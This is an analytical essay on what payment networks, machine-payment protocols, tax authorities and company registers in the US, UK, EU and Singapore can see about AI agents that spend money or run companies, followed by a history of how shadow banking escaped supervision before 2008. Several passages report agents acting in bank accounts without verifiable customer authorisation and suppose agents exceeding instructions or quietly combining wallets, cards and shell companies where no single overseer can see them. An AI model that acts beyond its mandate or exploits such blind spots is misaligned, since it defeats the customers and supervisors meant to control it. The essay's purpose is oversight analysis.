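An issuer usually gets no list of what the customer bought, although some business cards carry itemised data. It also lacks the customer's instructions to the agent, so, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) explains, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Panellists at a conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software. Banks care about this mainly because someone has to bear the loss when the agent makes a mistake.

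### How Visa and Mastercard mark an agent

Both networks have responded with programmes that identify agents using substitute card numbers, called tokens (unrelated to crypto tokens). A token works only in set circumstances, so a stolen one is of little use to a thief. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay already use them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives each registered agent its own token, from which the network and the card issuer can tell that an agent is paying and which one it is. Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme, announced the same month, also ties a token to a particular agent, and Visa can check a payment against limits the customer set beforehand.

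That helps the issuer, but the merchant needs to recognise an agent earlier, when it first arrives at the website and looks like any other bot. Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol for this purpose in October 2025. An approved agent attaches a cryptographic signature to each request to the shop, which looks up the agent's public key in a directory to check the signature. The signature also covers the time and the site, so nobody can copy it and use it elsewhere, and it indicates whether the agent has come to browse or to pay.

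These marks are the best way so far to recognise agents, at least for shopping, but they cover only agents that enrol. An agent can still type an ordinary card number into a checkout page, and nothing in the card system prevents this or distinguishes the result from any other online payment. Someone who gives an agent a company's virtual card details, much as Meow's customers can, may not be hiding anything, but the issuer might never learn that software chose the purchase.

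The mark also identifies the agent without showing what else the agent has. Mastercard could know that a registered agent bought $900 of computing without knowing about the agent's wallet or a second company with the same owner.

### When card data reach a public authority

Visa and Mastercard don't routinely send their transaction records to the US government. The Bank Secrecy Act's rules require a card network's operator to have an anti-money-laundering programme, mainly to keep out banks that pose a money-laundering risk. The operator doesn't have to file suspicious activity reports, but the cardholder's bank (the issuer) and the merchant's bank (the acquirer) do, so a public authority that learns of a suspicious card payment has usually heard about it from a bank.

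Otherwise an authority has to ask for records, typically with a subpoena or court order. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 limits how federal agencies can get an individual's bank records and often entitles the person to notice, but it doesn't protect corporations. The bank records of an agent's company may therefore be somewhat easier to obtain than those of its owner, once an agency has a reason to ask for them.

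Central banks in Europe oversee the card networks directly. The Bank of England supervises Visa Europe, and the European Central Bank oversees card schemes in the euro area. They are mainly concerned with whether the system is safe and keeps working, which doesn't require them to study individual cardholders. Joining a network's agent programme also doesn't put the agent on any public list. A network could end up with the world's best register of commercial agents, and regulators might see it only when they were already investigating something.

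### What machine-payment protocols record

Cards are awkward for very small purchases, such as a database query that costs a fraction of a cent, so technology companies have written protocols that let one program pay another over the web. The simplest is x402, which Coinbase started. It uses the web's old but rarely used status code 402, "Payment Required".

When the agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server answers with that code and a machine-readable bill. The agent signs a payment, usually in stablecoins, and repeats the request with the payment attached. Once the payment is verified, the server delivers the goods. The seller has a log of what the agent requested and which address paid, but the blockchain records only the transfer. An outsider can therefore see that one address paid another 40 cents, but not whether the money bought a weather forecast or a list of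 email addresses.

Protocols like x402 make payments by software a little easier to recognise. Companies known as facilitators often submit x402 payments to the blockchain, so anyone who knows their addresses can identify those payments. A program probably made them, but it could be a simple script rather than an AI agent, and its owner's name is no easier to find.

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, keeps fuller records. The seller issues a challenge, the agent returns a credential that proves payment, and the seller gives a receipt. The challenge can include a digital fingerprint of the exact request, so that nobody can reuse the payment for something else. But MPP also lets an agent deposit money once and then spend it through signed vouchers that never go on the blockchain, which makes thousands of tiny payments practical. The public ledger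 might then show just the deposit and the final settlement, and the two parties would again hold the details.

Mao and colleagues compared eight such protocols and related standards, and found that none covers every kind of risk they considered. They conclude that the records of x402 and MPP are "still insufficient for full regulatory compliance". Financial rules typically require an audit trail, and they think an agent's trail should include the reasoning behind each payment as well as the payment itself. This is difficult with language models, because an agent may take in thousands of pieces of data before one decision, and nobody can reliably trace which of them affected it.

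This judgement comes from reading specifications and other documents, and Mao and colleagues don't test the protocols against particular laws. The demand for reasoning also seems too strong as a general rule, because a bank doesn't ask a human customer to explain how they chose a cloud supplier. A more basic gap is that, as the survey describes them, neither protocol's records include the name of a legally responsible person. An investigator with the complete x402 logs for the $900 purchase would know what the agent bought and when, to the second, but might not know whose agent it was.

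Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) partly records the customer's intent. The customer signs a statement of what the agent may buy, and a separate signed record can show the card network and the issuer that an agent took part and whether a human was present. If banks and merchants adopted AP2 widely, issuers would have some of the information they now lack. Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted version of it in early 2026, when MPP was already running on Tempo and x402 had its first users.

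### What officials asked for in late 2026

On 2 September 2026, Heath Tarbert of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, told the House Financial Services Committee that AI agents need programmable means of payment that work around the clock. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that lawmakers pressed Circle on settlement by smart contract and on what identity controls are necessary when software starts a transaction. Tarbert is probably right that agents need to pay at all hours, though Circle would benefit if they paid in USDC. The identity question is harder because Circle can know its direct customers and still not know who holds most of its tokens.

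Later that month, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller discussed what banks now have to authenticate. Banks already had to verify that the person trying to pay is allowed to, and according to PYMNTS's *Fed's Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026), AI is forcing them to add another layer to that check.

Michael Barr, another Fed governor, gave some evidence in November that the problem already exists. He said that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation or confirmation that the actions matched the customers' instructions, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). This is mildly encouraging, because banks can recognise at least some agents that nobody has registered. The reports of the speech don't give the number of agents found, and there is no way to count those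 the banks missed. Barr was also worried that agents could move deposits at the first sign of trouble, leaving a bank and its supervisors less time to respond to a run. 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), a Chinese news report on the speech, lists the safeguards Barr wants, including checks for explicit consent to specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do.

Singapore has the most concrete plan. Chia Der Jiun, head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), said on 19 November that a financial institution today cannot know whether an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is following its instructions. MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol to provide this information. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that a bank would learn from the protocol who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority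 and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank could then set terms for the agent and give it a dedicated channel.

This would in effect be an agent identifier, and the mandate would put part of the intent layer in the bank's records. But many institutions have no terms or channels for agents yet, and *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) quotes Chia as saying that some users give agents their login details. The bank may then have trouble telling the agent from the customer. The new protocol can't help with that unless agents have a good reason to use the official channel.

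The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in October that it would develop a framework for agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The guidance it published in November leaves much of the work to firms, which should work out how to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) adds that the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls. The mention of wallets is unusual because the FCA is recognising that a bank may face an agent whose money comes from somewhere else. The FCA also warned that agents can blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated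 activity, and that calling a business a technology provider doesn't put it outside the rules.

PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) describes officials' shared concerns as keeping institutions accountable for the agents they deploy and finding out whether a customer's agent has authority to act. These are sensible priorities for protecting customers and settling who pays for mistakes, but they have less to do with assembled capabilities. An agent can have a verified owner, a valid mandate and a perfect record of staying within it, and still combine its wallet, card and company in a way that would alarm anyone who saw all three together. If the owner wanted that result, the agent would pass every check of its authority.

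### Crypto and card records compared

| Domain and record | Who holds it | Is an agent recognisable? | Who else may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crypto:** addresses, token, amount and time of each transfer | Everyone, on the public ledger | Rarely; known x402 facilitators suggest software | Anyone |
| **Crypto:** customer's identity, trades and withdrawals | The exchange | Only if the customer or the exchange's own checks reveal it | FinCEN, through reports of suspicion; the next financial firm, for transfers of $3,000 or more; investigators with legal authority |
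| **Crypto:** purchases and redemptions of stablecoins | The issuer, for its direct customers only | Not from the transfer itself | FinCEN and investigators, as for an exchange |
| **Crypto:** what the agent requested and paid for through x402 or MPP | Mainly the seller | Usually as software, but without its owner's name | Nobody routinely; investigators with legal authority |
| **Cards:** cardholder's identity, merchant, amount and time | The issuer | Yes, if the agent uses a registered token; otherwise seldom | FinCEN, through reports of suspicion; investigators with legal authority |
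| **Cards:** payments across many banks, by card number or token | The network | Yes, for agents in its programme | The banks involved; investigators with legal authority |
| **Cards:** items bought, account details and internet address | The merchant; its bank has sales totals | Yes, if the agent signs its requests; otherwise uncertain | FinCEN, if the merchant's bank reports a suspicion; investigators with legal authority |

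## What tax authorities and company registers can see

When an AI agent runs a company, the IRS also has the company's EIN application and, later, its tax returns, and a state registry has its formation papers. Neither office handles the company's payments, but they can often link the company to a named person, which a blockchain or card network usually can't. They learn very little about what the company does from week to week.

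### What an EIN application records

The application, Form SS-4, asks for the company's legal and trading names, its address, its legal form, the date it started, how many employees it expects and its main line of business. A software firm ticks "other" and describes itself in a few words. The form also asks for the responsible party's name and taxpayer number, usually a Social Security number.

That person must be able to direct the company's money. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* excludes, for example, a child who is entitled to property but can't manage it. It also bars nominees, people who help to set up a company but have little or no control over its assets, so an agent's owner can't lawfully name a friend or a formation service in that role. If several people qualify, the company chooses which to name. The company must report a change of responsible party within 60 days,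 though it is hard to see how the IRS would learn of a change that nobody reported.

The IRS accepts much of this information without checking it. An applicant in the United States can get an Employer Identification Number (EIN) online and use it immediately. According to *Assigning Employer Identification Numbers (EINs)* (2026), part of the IRS staff manual, employees ask for proof of state registration only when they find a possible duplicate or have some other specific need. Under separate IRS guidance, a foreign owner with no US taxpayer number can write "foreign" in the box for that number, but then has to apply by phone, fax or post. A bank may later accept the letter confirming an EIN as evidence about the company, but the letter is therefore rather weak evidence about who is behind it.

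Even so, the IRS may be better placed than anyone to notice that one person has many companies. Most applications include the responsible party's taxpayer number, so searching for that number could in principle find all of that person's companies. Someone who followed Meow's suggestion of a separate company for every agent would show up clearly. But owning many companies isn't a tax offence, and the search would miss anyone who wrote "foreign" instead of a number.

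### What arrives later

Suppose the agent's company forms in March 2026 as a one-owner LLC (a limited liability company, the usual form for a small US business). By default, the IRS treats the company as part of its owner for income tax, so the owner reports its income and costs on a personal return, due on 15 April 2027, or in October with an extension. The $900 cloud bill appears there only as part of a yearly total for business expenses.

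The IRS also gets reports from other firms, mainly so that it can check whether people have declared their income.

| Report | What it shows | What it leaves out | When 2026 data are due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1099-DA, from crypto exchanges | A customer's sales of crypto | Purchases; transfers to the customer's own wallet; most customers that are corporations; in many cases, stablecoin sales of up to $10,000 a year | End of March 2027 |
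| Form 1099-K, from a merchant's bank or payment processor | What the merchant received by card, month by month | What the merchant spent | End of March 2027 |
| Form 1099-NEC, from the company itself | Contractors it paid $2,000 or more | Payments by card; most contractors that are corporations | About the end of January 2027 |

Crypto exchanges had to start tracking sales for Form 1099-DA in 2025, and the first forms arrived in early 2026. The IRS had also planned to collect reports from some decentralised services, which let people trade from their own wallets, but Congress cancelled that rule in April 2025. An agent that trades only from a self-custodied wallet will therefore probably generate no reports.

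The card reports reveal little about spending. The $900 is included in the cloud supplier's total receipts, and the supplier's form doesn't identify the agent's company as the buyer. The contractor form may be the most useful of the three, because if an agent quietly hired a dozen people, the IRS would receive a list of them, provided the agent or its owner filed the form as the law requires.

Under the OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, crypto firms report their customers' yearly totals to the local tax authority, which passes them to the customer's home country. The totals include a figure that the US forms omit, the value sent to wallets that the firm can't link to another financial firm. An exchange in London would therefore have to report roughly how much the agent's company had moved into self-custody. The UK and the EU began collecting these data in January 2026, and the first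 exchanges between countries are due by the end of September 2027. The United States has committed to start in 2029.

A delay of nine months to a year and a half is acceptable for collecting tax but much too long for noticing a dangerous agent, which could set up a company, use it and abandon it before the first form arrived.

### What the IRS may tell others

Section 6103 of the tax code makes almost everything the IRS knows about a taxpayer confidential, including the EIN application. Congress wrote the present version in 1976, after the Nixon White House had sought the tax records of its opponents. An official who deliberately breaks the rule can go to prison for up to five years. The law has a long list of exceptions, and these are the most relevant to an agent's company:

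| Recipient | What it can get | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| A state tax agency | Returns and related information | A written request, for the purpose of enforcing state tax law |
| Federal criminal investigators | What the taxpayer filed | A judge's order, which needs reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime and that the records may be relevant, with no reasonable alternative source |
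| Federal criminal investigators | What others reported, such as an exchange's forms | A written request from a senior official that names the taxpayer and explains why the information is relevant |
| A federal agency that the IRS decides to alert | What others reported | Possible evidence of a federal crime |
| Federal or state law enforcement that the IRS decides to alert | Whatever is necessary to warn them | Imminent danger of death or physical injury |

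These exceptions suit an investigator who already has a suspect, but they are poorly suited to an assembled capability, because each part may be lawful and there may be no specific crime to name. The emergency exception is the closest fit, but someone at the IRS would have to recognise the danger from a form that lists an address and a line of business. There is no general exception for bank supervisors or AI safety bodies that want to look for unusual patterns.

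The IRS and FinCEN both belong to the Treasury, but information flows mostly from FinCEN to the IRS. IRS investigators can search the suspicious activity reports that FinCEN holds, whereas FinCEN's analysts can't browse tax returns for unusual companies. There is a good case for this secrecy, because people are more likely to declare their income honestly if they don't expect other agencies to read their returns. An exception for "possible AI risk" could also cover nearly any business.

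### What a state registry records

States aren't bound by such secrecy, but they also hold less information. Formation papers typically give the company's name, the name and address of a registered agent (a person or firm that accepts legal documents on its behalf) and the signature of whoever filed them. Ohio, where Manfred's company is registered, doesn't require an LLC to list its owners.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, compared states' filing requirements for companies in *Corporate Transparency* (2026). All states require a filing at formation and most require periodic reports, but only 30 collect the name and address of an LLC's members (its owners) or managers. Among the five states with the most companies, California, Florida and Texas ask an LLC to name a member or manager, while Delaware and New York don't. A manager named in a filing need not be an owner.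 A few places go further, such as Washington, D.C., which asks for the name of anyone who owns more than 10% of a company or controls it.

Delaware relies on the registered agent instead. Since 2019, registered agents there have had to keep a contact person on file for each company and take steps to verify the customer forming it, including checking sanctions lists. If an AI agent files the papers through such a firm, as Meow's agent presumably does, a private company may know the customer's name while the state doesn't.

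### The federal ownership database, 2021–2026

Congress tried to fill this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. Most small companies would have to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners were, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. New companies would also name the person who filed their formation papers. The database wasn't public, and was mainly for law enforcement, intelligence agencies and banks that had their customer's consent.

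Beneficial ownership reporting began in January 2024. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues describe in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* how courts blocked the rule nationwide in late 2024 and early 2025, and the Treasury then stopped enforcing it against US citizens and domestic companies. An interim rule of March 2025 exempted every company formed in the United States. The number of companies that had to report fell from about 32 million to about 20,000, all of them foreign.

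The Treasury made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026, although the courts hadn't forced it to. Titens (2026) recounts in *What Happened to FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act?* that a federal appeals court had found the law constitutional, although business groups asked the Supreme Court to review the question. FinCEN also said it would delete what US persons had already reported. According to Bisanz and colleagues, it plans to do this in a one-time deletion that won't cover anything filed after 10 February 2027.

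The Treasury's main reason for ending beneficial ownership reporting was the burden on small firms. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent said that the rule would spare millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* cites FinCEN's estimate that compliance would take 32.6 million firms more than 150 million hours and cost them nearly $30 billion in the first two years. That comes to about $900 and just under five hours per firm, which is a nuisance for a person who runs a business alone but unlikely to be ruinous. Many Republican attorneys general also object on constitutional grounds. Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court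 Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026) reports their view that the power to regulate companies belongs to the states.

Critics reply that the exemption covers exactly the companies criminals use. In the FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections*, the head of the national district attorneys' association says the exemption makes it harder for prosecutors investigating shell companies, which exist only on paper, to tell criminals from legitimate businesses. GAO points out that foreigners can generally form a US company as easily as residents can, so a rule aimed at foreign companies misses a foreigner who sets up a company in Delaware. GAO also found that the Treasury had offered no analysis to support its claim that reports from US companies weren't "highly useful" to investigators.

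I think GAO has the stronger argument on the narrow point about analysis, though neither side has much evidence.

A separate GAO review found that, as of March 2026, FinCEN was still auditing four pilot agencies and preparing to give more agencies access, so few investigators had had much chance to use the database. FinCEN also did little to check whether companies' reports were true.

On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn FinCEN's beneficial ownership reporting rule. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) lists Delaware and Nevada among them, both of which attract companies from across the country. The states have asked the court to stop FinCEN from deleting data while the case proceeds. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial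 Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that US companies remain exempt from reporting for now, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun the deletion.

The database did not record whether software ran a company, so it couldn't have identified an AI agent, but it could have shown that thirty companies, with accounts at thirty different banks, belonged to the same person. No federal body except the IRS now has a comparable list.

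### What banks still check

Banks must still check who owns the companies that open accounts with them, as a FinCEN rule has required since 2018. The Treasury cites these checks as one reason it can do without the database. GAO replies that the checks happen when a company opens an account, not when it forms, and that some transactions never go through a bank. Each bank also keeps its own results, so an investigator needs to know which bank to ask. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks had hoped to use the database for their own checks.

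Since February 2026, banks have not had to identify a company's owners every time it opens a new account. They must do so when the company opens its first account, when they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, and when their own risk procedures call for it. In September, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that a broader rewrite was under way, and FinCEN published its proposal on 17 November.

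WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal that would make February's relief permanent and confirm that banks may ask about owners' immigration status and right to work where other risks justify it. The proposal would also stop banks from accepting, in place of a Social Security number, the individual taxpayer identification number that the IRS gives to people who can't get one. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

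None of these changes concerns AI agents. The February relief makes sense for an ordinary firm, because asking the same owner the same questions five times achieves little. But when a firm uses an agent, control of the money may pass to software while the owner stays the same, and the opening of a second account would have been a natural time to ask whether this had happened.

### Registers in the UK and the EU

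The UK has moved in the opposite direction. Since November 2025, new company directors have had to verify their identity with Companies House, the national registry, typically by matching their face to a photo ID. Existing directors had to do the same over the following year, when their companies' annual filings came due. The requirement also covers "people with significant control", the UK's term for beneficial owners, whose names have been on a free public register since 2016. Each verified person gets a code that connects their roles in different companies. Every company must have at least one human director.

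EU countries keep central registers of beneficial owners too. These were open to the public until November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that unlimited access violated owners' privacy. Authorities and firms with anti-money-laundering duties can still use the registers, but journalists, campaigners and others must show a legitimate interest. A 2024 directive sets common rules for this access, and member states had to adopt them by July 2026.

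A London official worried about an AI agent's company could find a verified human within minutes. An official in Washington might need to subpoena a bank or get a court order for information from the IRS. Companies House has solved much of the problem of anonymous owners, but its register can't show whether the verified director makes the decisions or merely passed a face scan and left the rest to an agent.

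### Would a question on a form help?

Neither Form SS-4 nor the usual state formation papers include a question about whether software will run the company. Adding one would cost little, and there is a precedent. The IRS has asked about crypto on personal tax returns since the 2019 tax year and later added a similar question to business returns. The question can't uncover a hidden wallet, but it makes it harder for people to claim they didn't know crypto was taxable, and a deliberately false answer can be a crime.

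The wording of the question would matter a great deal. Nearly every company would soon answer yes to "Does your company use AI?" A narrower question might be whether an AI system can spend the company's money without a person approving each payment. Most owners could answer that, and their answers would at least give officials a count of such companies, which nobody has now.

People with something to hide would tick "no". Honest answers would also go out of date, because an owner can give an agent more freedom the day after filing. Asking every year would therefore be better than asking only when the company is formed.

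How useful the answers are also depends on who asks. Section 6103 would largely bar the IRS from sharing them. A state could publish them, but registries mostly just file what they receive. A bank could ask a follow-up question, compare the answer with the account's activity and report a suspicion to FinCEN. Banks therefore look like the best place to start, and anyone who agrees can suggest this in response to FinCEN's open proposal. This would still miss companies that get all their funds from a self-custodied wallet, and an administration that has just abolished one ownership form as too burdensome may not want to add to another.

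### Tax and company records compared

| Domain and record | Who holds it | Is an agent recognisable? | Who else may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax:** EIN application, with the responsible party and line of business | The IRS | No | State tax agencies; federal investigators, usually with a court order; law enforcement in an emergency |
| **Tax:** yearly returns | The IRS | No | As for the EIN application |
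| **Tax:** reports on crypto sales, card receipts and contractors | The IRS and the firm that filed the report | No | State tax agencies; federal criminal investigators, on a senior official's written request |
| **Tax:** yearly crypto totals under the OECD framework | Tax authorities in participating countries | No | The tax authority of the customer's home country |
| **Companies:** US formation papers and periodic reports | The state registry | No | Generally anyone |
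| **Companies:** owners that US companies reported before the exemption | FinCEN, until it deletes them | No | Law enforcement and other authorised users |
| **Companies:** owners identified when an account opens | Each bank | Only if the bank asks or notices | FinCEN, through reports of suspicion; investigators with legal authority |
| **Companies:** UK directors and owners | Companies House | No | Anyone, for most details |
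| **Companies:** EU beneficial owners | National registers | No | Authorities; firms with anti-money-laundering duties; others with a legitimate interest |

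## How shadow banking escaped supervision, and where the comparison with AI fails

Before 2008, US financial supervisors each saw only part of the financial system, much as banks, company registries and the IRS each see only part of what AI agents do now. The comparison has limits, which are easier to see if you know what an ordinary bank does.

### What a bank does

A bank uses short-term deposits to fund long-term loans. Its depositors can ask for their money on any day, while its mortgage customers may have thirty years to repay. *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes this as maturity transformation, one of three changes that a bank makes. Through liquidity transformation, depositors hold something they can spend at once, although the bank holds loans that it would struggle to sell quickly. Through credit transformation,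 the deposits are safer than the loans because the bank's shareholders bear the first losses.

Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans with $92 from depositors and $8 from shareholders. The bank could lose $8 on its loans before depositors lost anything. But if depositors want $30 back in a single day, the bank is in trouble even if every borrower is paying on time. It can't demand early repayment of a mortgage, and selling the loans in a hurry would bring in less than they are worth. Depositors know that whoever asks first gets the full amount, so a rumour can start a run.

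Governments protect banks from runs with deposit insurance, which removes most depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money, and with central bank loans to sound banks that are short of cash. In return, banks accept supervision and limits on their borrowing. Shadow banks made the same three changes without either protection, and mostly without the supervision.

### The chain of firms that did the same

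Pozsar and colleagues describe seven steps, each with its own type of firm and way of borrowing. An example, much like one of theirs, is a mortgage for a Californian with poor credit in 2006.

A finance company made the loan. It had no depositors, so it raised money by selling commercial paper, a short-term IOU that large investors buy. It then sold the loan to a conduit, a shell company that bought thousands of loans and funded the purchases by selling its own commercial paper, secured by the loans. A securities dealer moved the pool of loans into another shell company and sold bonds, called asset-backed securities (ABS), that paid out from the borrowers' repayments. The dealer divided the bonds into slices, so that holders of the safest slice were paid first.

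While looking for buyers, the dealer kept bonds on its books and borrowed against them, often overnight. The riskier slices were hard to sell, so dealers pooled them and sliced the pool again to make collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Rating agencies gave the top CDO slices their highest grade, AAA. Specialised vehicles then bought the highly rated bonds, also with short-term borrowing. The best known were structured investment vehicles (SIVs), many of which large banks had set up.

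Money market funds and similar investors supplied most of the cash for this by buying the short-term debt. A money market fund promised its shareholders $1 a share whenever they asked, so a company's treasurer could treat the fund much like a bank account.

| Step | Who did it | Who supervised it around 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the loan | Finance company | State licensing offices; the Federal Trade Commission, for consumer protection; the Federal Reserve could also set rules for mortgage lenders |
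| 2. Collect loans | Conduit | No one directly; bank supervisors could see the sponsoring bank's promises of support |
| 3. Turn loans into ABS | Dealer, through a shell company | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for the dealer and for disclosure in public sales |
| 4. Store ABS | Dealer | The SEC; also the Federal Reserve, if the dealer belonged to a banking group |
| 5. Repackage ABS as CDOs | Dealer, through a shell company | As for step 4, but most CDO sales were private, so the SEC didn't review the documents |
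| 6. Hold ABS and CDOs | SIV, hedge fund or similar vehicle | Mostly no one directly |
| 7. Supply the cash | Money market funds, other cash funds, securities lenders | The SEC, for money market funds; no single body for the rest |

Not every loan went through all seven steps. Good car loans usually took three, and the worse the loans, the more steps they needed to look safe enough for a money market fund. By June 2007 US shadow banks had liabilities of nearly $22 trillion, against about $14 trillion for ordinary banks. The $22 trillion includes the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it counts some money twice because one shadow bank's debt was often another's asset. Law professor Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, puts the sector at some $60 trillion, which is in line with later estimates for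 the whole world.

Much of shadow banking took place inside banking groups, in what Pozsar and colleagues call the "internal" system. In such a group, the bank made the loans, the group's dealer ran the conduit and created the bonds, and the group's asset manager ran the structured investment vehicle (SIV) that held the safest bonds. At least four entities besides the bank took part, but only the bank had deposit insurance and could borrow from the Federal Reserve (the Fed).

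The Fed supervised the parent company, so it was formally in charge of nearly the whole chain for these groups, though a 1999 law required it to rely as far as possible on examinations by each subsidiary's own regulator. The supervisors were therefore a little more to blame than the usual account suggests, in which each saw one part and none could have seen more.

### How a small haircut becomes a forced sale

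Dealers paid for many of their bonds through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, the dealer sells a bond and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a loan secured by the bond. Lenders protect themselves by lending a bit less than the bond is worth, and the difference is called the *haircut*.

With a 2% haircut, a dealer that holds $100 of bonds can borrow $98 and needs only $2 of its own money. With a 20% haircut, it can borrow $80 and needs $20. If lenders move from 2% to 20% overnight, a dealer with only $2 has to find another $18 by the morning or sell bonds. The sum for how much it must sell is simple:

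bonds the dealer can hold = its own money ÷ haircut

At a 2% haircut, a dealer with $2 of its own money can hold $2 ÷ 0.02, or $100, of bonds. If the haircut rises to 20%, it can hold only $2 ÷ 0.2, or $10, so it must sell $90 of its bonds. If the sale pushes the price down by 2%, the dealer loses its own $2, even if no homeowner has missed a payment. Other dealers' similar bonds are now worth less too, which gives their lenders a reason to ask for larger haircuts.

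The economists Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick later found that average haircuts on securitised bonds in loans between dealers rose from about zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. Haircuts changed much less where money market funds were the lenders. Lenders there who lost confidence mostly stopped lending, which for the borrower is like a haircut of 100%.

### The run of 2007–08

In August 2007 investors stopped renewing many conduits' commercial paper because they couldn't tell which conduits held bad mortgages. About $1.2 trillion of this paper was outstanding, and the total shrank around $350 billion by the end of the year. Many banks had promised to lend to their conduits if this happened, and some also rescued vehicles they had no clear duty to save. In December Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from structured investment vehicles onto its own books.

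The dealers were next. In March 2008 Bear Stearns, which depended heavily on repo, went from about $18 billion in cash and similar assets on a Monday to $2 billion by Thursday. The Fed helped JPMorgan Chase buy it. Nobody rescued Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy on 15 September with more than $600 billion in assets.

The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund with about $62 billion, had lent Lehman $785 million. A total loss on that loan would have reduced the value of each $1 share only to about 98.7 cents. But the fund had promised a full dollar to anyone who left, and within two days investors asked for roughly $40 billion. If they had all received a full dollar, the investors who stayed would have borne the whole loss on the remaining $22 billion, leaving each share worth about 96.4 cents. Each investor therefore had good reason to leave before the others. On 16 September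 the fund announced a price of 97 cents.

Investors took some $300 billion out of similar funds within about a week. The funds had been buying the commercial paper that ordinary companies issued to pay wages and suppliers, so the trouble spread beyond finance. The Treasury announced a guarantee for money market funds on 19 September.

Pozsar and colleagues conclude that the run ended only after official guarantees had entirely replaced private ones. The emergency programmes eventually covered all seven steps of the chain, from finance companies' commercial paper to the money market funds, but the system still shrank by about $5 trillion.

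### AIG and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Some of the private guarantees came from AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary of the insurance group AIG. It sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller takes a regular fee and makes up the buyer's loss if a bond fails. By 2007 its swaps covered about $79 billion of CDOs. Swaps weren't legally insurance, so the state insurance departments that supervised AIG's insurers didn't require reserves against them.

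AIG could get into trouble before the bonds failed, because the contracts obliged it to hand over cash as security if the bonds lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. Both happened, and on 16 September 2008 the Fed agreed to lend it $85 billion. Government commitments to AIG later peaked at about $182 billion. City A.M.'s *US watchdog panel slams AIG bailout* reported a 2010 forecast that taxpayers would lose $36 billion, but they eventually made about $23 billion.

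The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency, became the supervisor of the whole AIG group in 2000, long after Financial Products had started operating, according to the agency's testimony (OTS, 2010). The OTS specialised in savings banks, or thrifts, and *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), part of a report to Congress on the bailout, explains that it supervised AIG because the company owned a small thrift. That thrift had $1.1 billion in assets in 2010, about a thousandth of what AIG as a whole had before the crash.

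Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight* quotes Scott Polakoff, acting director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), accepting some of the responsibility before a Senate committee. He said his office had not fully assessed how vulnerable AIG's complex instruments were. The OTS had formal responsibility for the group, although AIG is often cited as a company that fell between regulators. Naming an agency the "group" or "system" supervisor wouldn't by itself have helped, because the OTS didn't understand AIG's most dangerous business.

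### No data, no mandate, or no action

Some of the information that supervisors needed didn't exist in any usable form. The Fed's statistics left out many shadow banks. No agency had a full record of who had sold credit default swaps to whom, so in September 2008 officials had to guess which firms AIG's failure might bring down. Paech draws his first lesson for digital regulation from gaps like these. He argues that governments must set up reporting duties and disclosure standards in advance so that they can see a risk.

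Other parts of shadow banking had no supervisor. A 2000 law put most privately traded derivatives outside the authority of both the SEC and the commodities regulator. In 2006 a court struck down the SEC's attempt to make hedge fund advisers register. An official worried about structured investment vehicles could have collected every fact about them and would still have had no direct power over most of them.

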